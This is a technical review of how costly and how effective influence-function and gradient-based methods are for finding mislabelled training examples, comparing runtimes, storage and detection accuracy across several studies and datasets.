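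The same test also shows how much time curvature adds when the measurement includes the gradients. Without projection, EK-FAC in dattri-LLM took five times as long as the inner product (223 seconds against 45), but with projection it took 1.4 times as long (58 against 41). dattri-LLM and Bergson took nearly the same time to compute the projected inner product (41 and 39 seconds), because running the model once took most of the time. On the model with 110 billion parameters, projected EK-FAC took 23% longer than the inner product.

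The throughput figures also include start-up work that would matter less in a larger job. At its fastest, dattri-LLM finished all 512 texts in 0.8 seconds. Bergson's rate for the inner product fell only from 68.8 to 39.8 texts per second when the model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so much of its time on the small model probably went into something other than arithmetic. The libraries could differ less in a search through 50,000 examples.

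### Recording gradients during training

Ordinary training doesn't keep each example's gradient, but *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) records projected per-example gradients and K-FAC statistics during the training backward pass. This avoids a separate pass over the data and so reduces arithmetic.

Nautival fine-tuned Pythia-1B with LoRA on an A100 GPU for 200 steps, with eight texts per step, and repeated the run ten times for each program. Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time. LogIX added 10.7% when, like Traceprop, it gathered everything during training, and 147.9% in its default mode, which collects curvature in a separate pass. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Traceprop added 11.3% and the faster LogIX mode added 27.0%.

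These percentages depend heavily on the length of training. The separate curvature pass adds such a large percentage because the fine-tuning run was only about as long as one pass. A ResNet-34 that trains for 100 epochs already makes 100 passes, so one more at the end adds only about 1%, less than recording throughout training would add at a 2.6% overhead.

Two further obstacles apply to image classifiers. Gradients from different training steps come from different versions of the model, so the resulting scores are closer to TracIn than to influence at the final parameters. Nautival advises against using the per-example method with batch normalisation, which ResNet-34 uses.

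### Storage and data transfer

Reading stored gradients from disk can take far longer than the arithmetic. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LoRIF* for LoGra, using GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and 233,000 training texts. The projected gradients took up 575 gibibytes. Scoring all the texts for 1,000 queries took 211 seconds, and 96% of that time was spent loading gradients.

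With a single summed reference gradient, scoring would take a thousandth as many multiplications, about 3 × 10¹¹. At 10¹³ operations per second, these would take 0.03 seconds, but reading from disk would still take over three minutes.

LoRIF reduces the amount of data read by compressing the gradients further. LoGra leaves each layer's gradient as a matrix with d₁ columns and d₂ rows. LoRIF approximates this matrix as a sum of c products of two vectors and stores only the vectors, which take c(d₁ + d₂) numbers instead of d₁d₂. For a layer of GPT-2 small with d₁ = 96 and d₂ = 384, one product takes 480 numbers instead of 36,864. Compression with c = 1 cut the total time from 211 to 11 seconds.

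LoRIF also avoids storing the inverse of the full curvature matrix. It finds the r directions of strongest curvature, collects them in a matrix V, and uses

(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/λ) (I − V S Vᵀ)

Here S is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each direction is c/(c + λ), where c is now the curvature along that direction. Unlike scores from Arnoldi iteration, these scores keep the flat directions and treat their curvature as zero. For a projected gradient with D dimensions, memory falls from D² to Dr numbers. This second approximation reduced the total time to 7 seconds.

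On GPT-2 small, a single product (c = 1) captures only 30–38% of the squared size of the projected gradients. Li, Le and colleagues measured quality by the rank correlation between the outputs predicted from the scores and the actual outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. At the same projection size, c = 1 lowered this correlation from 0.31 to 0.19, even with the curvature matrix left intact. LoRIF makes up for the loss by starting from a larger projection. At a nearly equal correlation of about 0.21, it used about a ninth of LoGra's storage (16.6 gibibytes against 143.7) and a little under half its time (25.5 seconds against 56.3). LoRIF's most accurate setting used less storage than LoGra's but took longer, 287 seconds against 211, because rebuilding and projecting the gradients adds arithmetic.

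Li, Le and colleagues also applied LoRIF to Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Scoring a batch of 1,000 queries took 222.5 seconds and 334 gibibytes with LoRIF, compared with 1,088 seconds and 1,815 gibibytes with LoGra. Repeatedly retraining such a large model was infeasible, so they judged quality by taking one more training step on each query's top-ranked examples. This step raised the probability of the query text more with LoRIF's examples than with LoGra's.

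Data transfer also matters inside a graphics card. A sparse random projection saves arithmetic, but its random pattern of non-zero entries scatters the memory accesses (Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci, 2026, *FlashSketch*). Several threads may also try to add to the same number, and the card then has to process the additions one after another. FlashSketch arranges the non-zero entries in blocks so that each group of threads can add up its own part of the result in fast on-chip memory.

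On an RTX 4090 card, FlashSketch was on average 4.2 times as fast as an earlier sparse program and 7.6 times as fast as a dense projection at approximating inner products. The dense projection therefore took only about 1.8 times as long as the earlier sparse program, although a dense projection to 1,024 dimensions requires 128 times as many multiplications as a sparse one with eight non-zero entries per column. In an attribution program for a small MNIST network, FlashSketch made the projection step up to 3.2 times as fast, but this figure excludes the time spent computing gradients.

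The running time of a dense projection can be equally hard to predict. TRAK's operation count grows in proportion to the number of projected dimensions, but Park and colleagues report that their program could use up to 80,000 dimensions without taking much longer to run.

### Spreading preparation over many queries

Preparing stored gradients is a one-time cost, whereas each new batch of queries costs only the time to load and score. A method with slower preparation but faster queries wins after enough batches:

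break-even number of batches = extra preparation time / time saved per batch

Li, Le and colleagues give these figures for LoGra and LoRIF, with LoGra first in each pair:

| Model | Preparation | Time per batch | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16 and 18 minutes | 16.4 and 2.93 seconds | 8.9 batches |
| OLMo-3-7B | 68 and 72 hours | 782 and 470 seconds | 46 batches |
| Apertus-70B, faster setting | 180 and 186 hours | 1,088 and 222.5 seconds | 25 batches |
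| Apertus-70B, more accurate setting | 180 and 200 hours | 1,088 and 844 seconds | 295 batches |

The preparation times are rounded, so the break-even points are approximate. Each batch has 487 queries for GPT-2 small and 1,000 for the other models.

Searching for wrong labels with one summed reference gradient takes a single query. On Apertus-70B, LoGra would need 180 hours of preparation and about 18 minutes of scoring, so even instant scoring would save less than 0.2% of the total. LoRIF's faster setting would make the whole job about 3% longer. The stored gradients can't be reused after the user cleans the labels and retrains the model, because they were computed with the old parameters. They are reusable only for scoring the same model against another reference set.

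Storing gradients can still help a single search when the method uses curvature, because the program uses the gradients once to estimate the curvature and again for scoring. For GPT-2 small, reading the largest LoGra store took over three minutes, while computing and saving it took 23.5 minutes. Hessian-free scoring, by contrast, uses each training gradient only once.

Preparation can save time within a single search if it reduces the computation for each training example rather than for each query. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes gradient similarities for a small sample of data and trains a compact text model to imitate the ranking. The model then scores the remaining examples without any gradients. In a search for 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 texts, preparation took 247 seconds and scoring took 126. The fastest gradient method took 1,373 seconds, and DataInf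 took 5,037. In a separate test, preparation saved time overall after 7,100 examples compared with one gradient method and after 25,000 compared with LoGra, both of which ran on a smaller stand-in model.

A set of 50,000 examples would exceed both thresholds. But Kachler and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply on kinds of data absent from the preparation sample. They also trained the text model on cosine similarity, which ignores gradient magnitude, and a large magnitude is one of the main signs of a wrong label.

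### Batching and parallel hardware

Graphics processors are fast because they perform thousands of operations at once, so a program that handles examples one by one uses only a small part of their capacity. Starting an operation typically takes several microseconds, however small the operation is. DataInf needs about 20,000 multiplications per image for the last layer of a CIFAR-10N network, which would take two nanoseconds at 10¹³ multiplications per second, but Chhabra and colleagues' time works out at 78 microseconds per image. Starting about ten small operations per image would be enough to explain the difference, though neither group describes its program in enough detail to check.

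Nautival found a similar delay with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Recording the gradients took about 45 milliseconds, and the CPU, not the GPU, limited the speed of this step.

Larger batches can handle more work while adding little time. In Liu and colleagues' test on Pythia-410M, going from one query to 16 raised dattri-LLM's time for projected EK-FAC from 58 to 59 seconds and its memory use from 10 to 18 gigabytes. Programs that need less memory therefore also gain speed indirectly, because they can use larger batches. With EK-FAC on the 3-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM fitted 32 texts on each card and Kronfluence fitted eight.

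Using several processors shortens the runtime without reducing the amount of computation. Jung and colleagues computed last-layer self-influence for three independently initialised ResNet-18 networks and kept only the images that all three ranked highly. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this took 11.46 minutes on RTX 2080 Ti hardware when the networks ran one after another, and 3.86 minutes when they ran in parallel. If each network had its own card, the parallel run used about 11.6 card-minutes in total, so it would save no money for a user who rents cards by the hour.

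Jung and colleagues report that their complete method took 12.54 minutes, or 4.94 in parallel, compared with 22.55 minutes for ordinary training. Both of the method's times are the sum of self-influence time and 1.08 minutes of fine-tuning, so the five epochs of training for each of the three networks must be either included in the self-influence time or left out. They also computed self-influence in JAX but trained the other models in PyTorch, so the comparison mixes software.

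Exact last-layer self-influence for 50,000 images should take about 0.3 seconds per network, based on its operation count. The measured time is almost four minutes, so it probably consists mainly of training, forward passes and software overhead. It is therefore a poor measure of how fast the self-influence formula itself can run.

### What a fair timing report must state

A saving in arithmetic usually carries over to other machines, although the resulting speed-up varies. A saving in data transfer may not carry over at all. In *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024), removing memory look-ups from a projection made it much faster on Google's tensor processors. On graphics processors, the same change mainly reduced peak memory, by a factor of up to 2.4. A timing report therefore needs enough detail for readers to tell these effects apart:

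- The stages that the time covers. Park and colleagues, for example, separate the time to train one model from the time to compute and project its gradients, and multiply both by the number of models.
- The numbers of training and reference examples, the layers and their parameter count, the positions per example, and any projection. For iterative or ensemble methods, the report also needs the number of solver iterations, checkpoints or models.
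- The hardware, number of processors, numerical precision and batch size. If several processors share the work, total processor time belongs next to the elapsed time.
- Peak memory and disk space, including the settings of any run that failed. The memory failures on CIFAR-100N are hard to interpret without them.
- Preparation time and time per query, listed separately, with the number of queries.
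- How the timer worked. Graphics processors run behind the program that controls them, so the program has to wait for them to finish before it stops the timer. Warm-up runs and repeated measurements are also necessary, especially for times below a second.
- Whether the baseline does the same work. Nautival noticed that LogIX freezes some parameters that ordinary training would update, which made its overhead look smaller than it was. Nautival unfroze them before timing.

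The report must also give the accuracy on the user's own task, measured with the same settings as the runtime. Neither texts per second on a language model nor the ability to predict the effects of retraining measures how well a method finds wrong labels. In Nautival's separate test of label errors, self-influence with TRAK's curvature correction reached an AUC of 0.781, while the gradient norm, which needs no curvature or projection, reached 0.795.

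## Detection experiments: what the extra computation buys

Hessian-based scores are worth their extra computation only if they find more wrong labels than gradients or losses do. Early evidence suggested that a rough approximation of the Hessian was enough. In 2021, Schioppa and colleagues used self-influence to retrieve mislabelled MNIST digits, and Arnoldi iteration with 100 directions detected them almost as well as the much slower LiSSA. Later experiments compared Hessian-based methods with scores that don't use the Hessian.

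### The half-moons test

Chhabra and colleagues arranged 250 training points in two interlocking half-moons and flipped the labels of 20. They trained a small neural network, removed the points each method flagged, retrained, and measured accuracy on 100 test points.

| Method | Detection accuracy (%) | Test accuracy after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 90 |
| Inner product | 82 | 91 |
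| LiSSA | 82 | 91 |
| DataInf | 82 | 91 |
| Self-LiSSA | 82 | 90 |
| Exact Hessian | 90 | 90 |
| Self-DataInf | 90 | 87 |
| Gradient L1 or L2 norm | 98 | 87 |
| Isolation Forest | 96 | 96 |

If detection accuracy counts all 250 points, 82% means 45 mistakes. Only 20 labels are wrong, so at least 25 of those mistakes are false alarms. Exact inversion results in 25 mistakes, so accurate curvature did improve detection here, but using gradient norms results in only five and requires no Hessian.

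The inner product, LiSSA and DataInf have identical results in both columns. The simplest explanation is that LiSSA and DataInf barely changed the inner product's ranking, as happens when damping is strong or a solver stops early.

The test accuracies are too noisy to rank most of the methods. Chhabra and colleagues report no standard deviations for them, and with 100 test points, the sampling error at 90% accuracy is about three percentage points. The results from 87% to 91% are all within that margin of 90%, and only Isolation Forest's 96% stands out.

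Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with 200 points, 20 of them mislabelled, and published the result as a plot. Inner-product scores separated the mislabelled points from the rest, whereas scores that used an inverse Hessian mixed them together. On a linear problem with a convex loss, the two kinds of score agreed almost perfectly.

### Removing 5% of the CIFAR-N images

Both groups also tested their methods on human label errors. They removed the 2,500 most suspicious images according to each method and retrained a ResNet-34 five times. The tables give test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. These are the results from Chhabra and colleagues:

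| Method | Worst | Random 1 | Aggregate | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 82.27 ± 0.37 | 89.17 ± 0.31 | 90.87 ± 0.23 | 57.36 ± 0.43 |
| Probability of the label | 83.65 ± 0.21 | 90.09 ± 0.17 | 91.38 ± 0.19 | 60.51 ± 0.51 |
| Inner product | 83.38 ± 0.58 | 89.98 ± 0.20 | 91.47 ± 0.21 | 60.73 ± 0.38 |
| LiSSA | 83.38 ± 0.58 | 90.05 ± 0.31 | 91.49 ± 0.34 | 60.48 ± 0.29 |
| DataInf | 83.40 ± 0.56 | 90.05 ± 0.38 | 91.46 ± 0.17 | 60.70 ± 0.31 |
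| Self-LiSSA | 83.01 ± 0.34 | 89.58 ± 0.11 | 92.07 ± 0.15 | 59.48 ± 0.43 |
| Self-DataInf | 83.15 ± 0.22 | 89.81 ± 0.37 | 91.41 ± 0.17 | 60.56 ± 0.28 |
| Gradient L1 norm | 84.20 ± 0.19 | 90.66 ± 0.33 | 91.86 ± 0.14 | 60.32 ± 0.42 |
| Gradient L2 norm | 82.99 ± 0.54 | 90.25 ± 0.22 | 92.21 ± 0.14 | 61.40 ± 0.22 |
| Isolation Forest | 83.72 ± 0.18 | 90.20 ± 0.07 | 91.36 ± 0.09 | 60.99 ± 0.27 |

Yang and colleagues give no standard deviations for training without removal:

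| Method | Worst | Random 1 | Aggregate | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 85.66 | 90.25 | 91.62 | 56.41 | 80.54 |
| Inner product | 86.31 ± 0.35 | 90.82 ± 0.08 | 92.42 ± 0.17 | 60.59 ± 0.20 | 81.19 ± 0.22 |
| LiSSA | 85.97 ± 0.47 | 90.98 ± 0.16 | 92.13 ± 0.29 | 59.24 ± 0.39 | 81.93 ± 0.14 |
| DataInf | 86.22 ± 0.13 | 90.79 ± 0.21 | 91.88 ± 0.39 | 58.40 ± 0.22 | 81.60 ± 0.23 |
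| EK-FAC | 83.25 ± 0.38 | 90.47 ± 0.10 | 91.76 ± 0.23 | 59.91 ± 0.90 | 80.89 ± 0.54 |
| Self-LiSSA | 85.73 ± 0.41 | 90.66 ± 0.35 | 91.91 ± 0.17 | 61.56 ± 0.56 | 81.23 ± 0.24 |
| Self-TracIn, last checkpoint | 86.00 ± 0.18 | 90.43 ± 0.24 | 92.03 ± 0.09 | 61.99 ± 0.29 | 81.82 ± 0.34 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | 85.18 ± 1.05 | 88.09 ± 0.24 | 90.48 ± 0.12 | 56.47 ± 1.87 | 80.12 ± 0.57 |
| IP Ensemble | 86.50 ± 0.35 | 91.28 ± 0.29 | 92.26 ± 0.19 | 62.25 ± 0.54 | 82.35 ± 0.55 |

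The standard deviations describe single runs. The difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of √((s₁² + s₂²)/5), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. With so many comparisons, a sensible threshold for a real difference is three standard errors, or about 0.6 points if both standard deviations are 0.3.

By this standard, LiSSA and DataInf never differ from the inner product in Chhabra and colleagues' results. On the "worst" labels, LiSSA and the inner product have the same mean and standard deviation, so they may have removed almost the same images. The probability that the network assigns to each label performs as well as all three methods and takes one forward pass. Ranking examples by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by loss.

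The L1 norm of the gradient beats the inner product on all three CIFAR-10N sets, though only narrowly on "worst", and the L2 norm beats it on "aggregate" and CIFAR-100N. The L1 norm is 1.21 points ahead of the L2 norm on "worst", a surprisingly large gap between two measures of the same gradient's size.

The results vary about as much with the number of images removed as with the choice of method. On the "worst" labels, LiSSA's accuracy was 84.51% after removing 2.5% of the images, 83.38% after removing 5% and 84.25% after removing 7.5%. Chhabra and colleagues name the L2 norm at 2.5% as the best result on these labels, but its accuracy of 84.48% is slightly below LiSSA's 84.51%.

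Yang and colleagues' results differ more between methods. Compared with the inner product, LiSSA is 0.74 points better on Animal-10N but 1.35 worse on CIFAR-100N. DataInf is 2.19 points worse on CIFAR-100N, with no clear difference elsewhere. EK-FAC is clearly worse on all three CIFAR-10N sets, by 3.06 points on the "worst" set. Self-LiSSA, which adds curvature to self-influence, never clearly beats Self-TracIn in this table.

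IP Ensemble clearly beats the single inner product on "random 1", CIFAR-100N and Animal-10N. Computing gradients for five copies of the model therefore seems to have improved detection more than approximating the inverse Hessian did, although the identical results for different dropout rates cast some doubt on this.

Neither group retrained after removing random images, so the tables don't show how much of each gain comes from the choice of images. The standard deviations may also be too small, because Yang and colleagues appear to have scored the images with a single trained model before retraining five times, and scores can change from one trained model to the next. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST and found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK selected different examples when the order of the training data changed. Swapping the first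 two images of one class greatly lowered the score of the image that had come first.

### Why memorised labels are hard to find

A November 2026 study by Li and colleagues measured detection directly, in models that had memorised their wrong labels. They fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, on 11 noisy label sets each, for a total of 22 settings. The sets include human errors, labels from web searches, and random flips of 20% to 60% of the labels. They ran training five times in each setting and scored the same 5,000 training images every time.

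Most scores had lost much of their accuracy by the end of training. These are the mean AUCs over the 22 settings:

| Score | Mean AUC | Uses earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Label vote of the ten nearest neighbours | 0.733 | No |
| Self-influence | 0.827 | No |
| Gradient norm | 0.830 | No |
| Loss | 0.838 | No |
| Similarity of final-layer features to the class average | 0.888 | No |
| TracIn self-influence over five checkpoints | 0.935 | Yes |
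| Label-swap audit | 0.949 | No |

The loss and self-influence fail for the same reason. If q is the probability that the network gives to an example's label, the gradient is

gᵢ = −(1 − q) ∇φ

Here φ is the network's output for the label minus a weighted average of its outputs for the other classes. Memorising the label pushes q towards 1 and the gradient towards zero. Hessian-free self-influence contains the factor (1 − q)², which falls 2,500-fold when q rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Correctly labelled examples already had small gradients, so the gap between them and the mislabelled examples closes.

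Including the Hessian is unlikely to prevent this. For any fixed H, making a gradient 100 times smaller makes the score gᵢᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹gᵢ 10,000 times smaller. The Gauss–Newton curvature of the cross-entropy loss also approaches zero as the network becomes certain of its labels. A fixed damping λ then increasingly outweighs the curvature, and the score approaches the Hessian-free one. This is a prediction from the formulas, and Li and colleagues did not test any Hessian-based scores.

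### The label-swap audit

The audit that Li and colleagues propose removes the size of the gradient by dividing the absolute value of each entry by the sum of all the absolute values. The result, called the gradient allocation, shows what share of the example's gradient falls on each of the network's parameters. A gradient of (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and one of (0.006, −0.003, 0.001) both have the allocation (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the factor 1 − q cancels.

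The audit then works as follows:

1. Compute each example's allocation under its given label, and average the allocations of all examples with the same label.
2. For each example, find the other class whose average allocation is most similar, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
3. Compute the allocation again with that class as the label.
4. For each of the two labels, calculate a margin, which is the similarity to that label's class average minus the highest similarity to any other class average.
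5. Flag the example if the alternative label has the larger margin.

If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", its gradient combines the network's response to a cat with the error signal for "dog", so the allocation resembles neither class well. Relabelling the image as "cat" makes the two parts match. The audit needs no trusted labels or threshold, and it also produces a suggested label. It isn't an influence score, because it doesn't estimate a change in any loss.

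The cancellation is exact only for the factor 1 − q. Training also changes the direction of ∇φ, most of all in the last layers. On the "worst" labels, the audit had an AUC of 0.618 with only the classifier's last layer, 0.919 with the last block of ViT-S and 0.965 with the last four blocks. Restricting gradients to the last layer, which makes most influence methods computationally feasible, therefore discards much of the signal that remains after memorisation. The last layer alone was enough after two epochs, with an average AUC of 0.957 over the 11 ViT-S settings, but this average fell to 0.654 by the end of training.

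Some of the audit's computation can be skipped with little loss of AUC. Skipping the second label lowers the AUC on "worst" only from 0.965 to 0.960 and cuts the time for 50,000 images from 146 to 68 seconds. The second label matters more for automatic flagging, where it raises recall from 64% to 72%. Using a random tenth of the 2.95 million gradient entries gives almost the same AUC as using all of them.

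The audit's advantage is largest on errors between similar classes. When Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to one similar class, the audit reached an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.709 for TracIn and 0.590 for the loss.

The audit is less reliable on text. Across nine settings with three language models, its mean AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.760 for TracIn and at most 0.58 for the other scores. The difference from TracIn isn't statistically significant, but TracIn was ahead in seven of the nine settings. With the largest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the audit took 16 minutes for 5,000 texts. At that rate, all 50,000 texts would take 160 minutes, longer than the 129 minutes that training took.

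### An early checkpoint and a forward pass

The memorisation problem mostly disappears if the user has saved an early checkpoint. The next table gives AUCs for ViT-S, which trained for 40 epochs:

| Labels | Loss, final | Self-influence, final | TracIn, five checkpoints | Label-swap, final | Loss, epoch 2 | Label-swap, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
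| CIFAR-10N random 1 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.985 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random flips | 0.757 | 0.734 | 0.842 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.912 | 0.932 | 0.944 |

After two epochs, the loss detects mislabelled images better than TracIn on all five label sets and better than the final model's audit on four. Computing the loss takes one forward pass per image and no gradients. Running the audit on the same checkpoint raises the detection score by between 0.001 and 0.012, so the extra gradient computation improves detection only slightly at this stage.

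Someone with only the final model and the training recipe could recreate an early checkpoint. Forty epochs took about half an hour, so two would take about a minute and a half.

The best epoch for the audit depends on the data. Two epochs were enough here because the networks were pretrained and CIFAR has many images per class. On a dataset of 1,000 species with 50 images each and 40% of the labels changed to related species, the audit's AUC was 0.756 after two epochs and peaked at 0.854 after ten. Two epochs were also too few for Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, where the audit flagged many correct labels that the network hadn't yet learned.

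### Confident learning

Confident learning avoids memorisation by checking each label with a model that was not trained on it. Li and colleagues split the training set into four parts and trained four new models, each on three parts, to predict the labels of the remaining part. An image is suspicious if the predicted probability of its given label is low.

The table compares it with the other scores on the 11 noisy ViT-S settings. Without any removal, the mean test accuracy was 77.3%.

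| Score | Time for 50,000 images | Mean AUC | Wrong labels among removed images | Test accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | about 10 seconds | 0.845 | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| Self-influence | about 34 seconds | 0.834 | – | – |
| TracIn, five checkpoints | about 3 minutes | 0.934 | – | – |
| Label-swap audit | 146 seconds | 0.958 | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Confident learning | about 23 minutes | 0.969 | 84.6% | 90.3% |

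Li and colleagues measured only the last two times. The others are estimates based on the 68 seconds that two passes with gradients take, assuming the forward pass takes a third of the time in each.

For the same number of images, confident learning takes about nine times as long as the audit. The reported factor of about 100 compares 23 minutes for confident learning on all 50,000 images with 14 seconds for the audit on 5,000.

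The extra time brings no clear improvement. The difference in AUC isn't statistically significant (p = 0.21), and test accuracy after removal is practically equal. Confident learning finds more of the mislabelled examples in most settings but also removes more correctly labelled ones. When 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class were changed to one similar class, confident learning's AUC fell to 0.691, probably because all four models learned the same systematic confusion.

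Unlike the CIFAR-N comparisons, these experiments included a random-removal control. Removing as many random images as the audit flagged, up to 57% of the training set, changed test accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gains came from removing the specific images the audit flagged.

### The disagreement over checkpoints

Yang and colleagues found that averaging TracIn scores over several checkpoints reduced accuracy. Mean accuracy after retraining was 80.07% with TracIn, compared with 82.27% with the inner product at the final model and 80.90% when no examples were removed. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, summing over checkpoints raised the AUC from 0.827 to 0.935.

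The two groups used the name TracIn for different scores. Yang and colleagues computed validation-based influence, whose signs can cancel between checkpoints. Li and colleagues summed self-influence, which is never negative. Memorised labels have tiny gradients at late checkpoints, so those checkpoints add little to the sum, and it behaves much like a score from early in training. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* supports the general point that such scores needn't agree. In its logistic regression experiments, changing what a score measured changed the ranking even when every quantity was exact.

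Averaging doesn't always hurt signed scores. IP Ensemble also averages validation-based scores over several models, and in Yang and colleagues' same retraining test it did better than the single inner product, while TracIn did worse. IP Ensemble and TracIn differ mainly in which models they use, so the choice of checkpoints must matter. Yang and colleagues don't say which checkpoints they used for TracIn, but early ones may have noisy validation gradients, which self-influence doesn't use.

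The choice of outcome measure is a less convincing explanation. A score with a high AUC could still produce small accuracy gains when only 5% of the images are removed, but on "random 1" TracIn lowered accuracy by 2.16 points, more than any random removal did in Li and colleagues' experiments. TracIn must have selected unusually useful images for removal, perhaps by taking too many from one class or by scoring them with the wrong sign.

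The final models probably differed too. On the "worst" labels, Yang and colleagues' ResNet-34 reached 85.66% accuracy without removing any examples, while Li and colleagues' ViT-S reached 72.1%, although the ViT-S was more accurate on the cleaner labels. This suggests that the ResNet-34 had memorised fewer of the wrong labels, so earlier checkpoints would have helped it less.

Neither study compares signed scores with self-influence at the same checkpoints, so how much each difference contributes is uncertain. The results do agree that a well-chosen early checkpoint can beat a sum over many, as the loss at epoch 2 did in nearly every comparison Li and colleagues report.

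### When curvature has helped

Hessian-based scores occasionally do better. Besides LiSSA's advantage on Animal-10N, Self-LiSSA beat Self-TracIn by 1.01 points, far above the noise, when Yang and colleagues used a vision transformer on the "aggregate" labels. But with another network, MLP-Mixer, Self-LiSSA was 0.67 points worse on CIFAR-100N and 1.25 points worse on Animal-10N. A user could not predict from these results when curvature will help.

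On the ImageNet subset, where 40% of the labels were wrong, Chhabra and colleagues raised accuracy from 49.2% to 51.5% with DataInf. The gradient L1 norm achieved the same 51.5% in a quarter of the time. In Nautival's test, the gradient norm performed slightly better.

The extra computation helps most clearly in a different task, finding the training prompts of the same type as a test prompt. Chhabra and colleagues used influence scores to do this for a language model fine-tuned on 900 prompts of ten types. On maths problems, DataInf had an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.724 for the inner product. One likely reason is that DataInf reduces the effect of very large gradients, which can otherwise dominate the comparison regardless of the prompt's subject. Wrong labels, however, are often detectable because they produce unusually large gradients.

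*Better Hessians Matter* found that more accurate curvature estimates improve predictions of what happens after retraining. Their effect on detecting wrong labels is still largely untested, because neither CIFAR-N study ran exact inversion, and the approximations they used sometimes behaved almost like the identity matrix.
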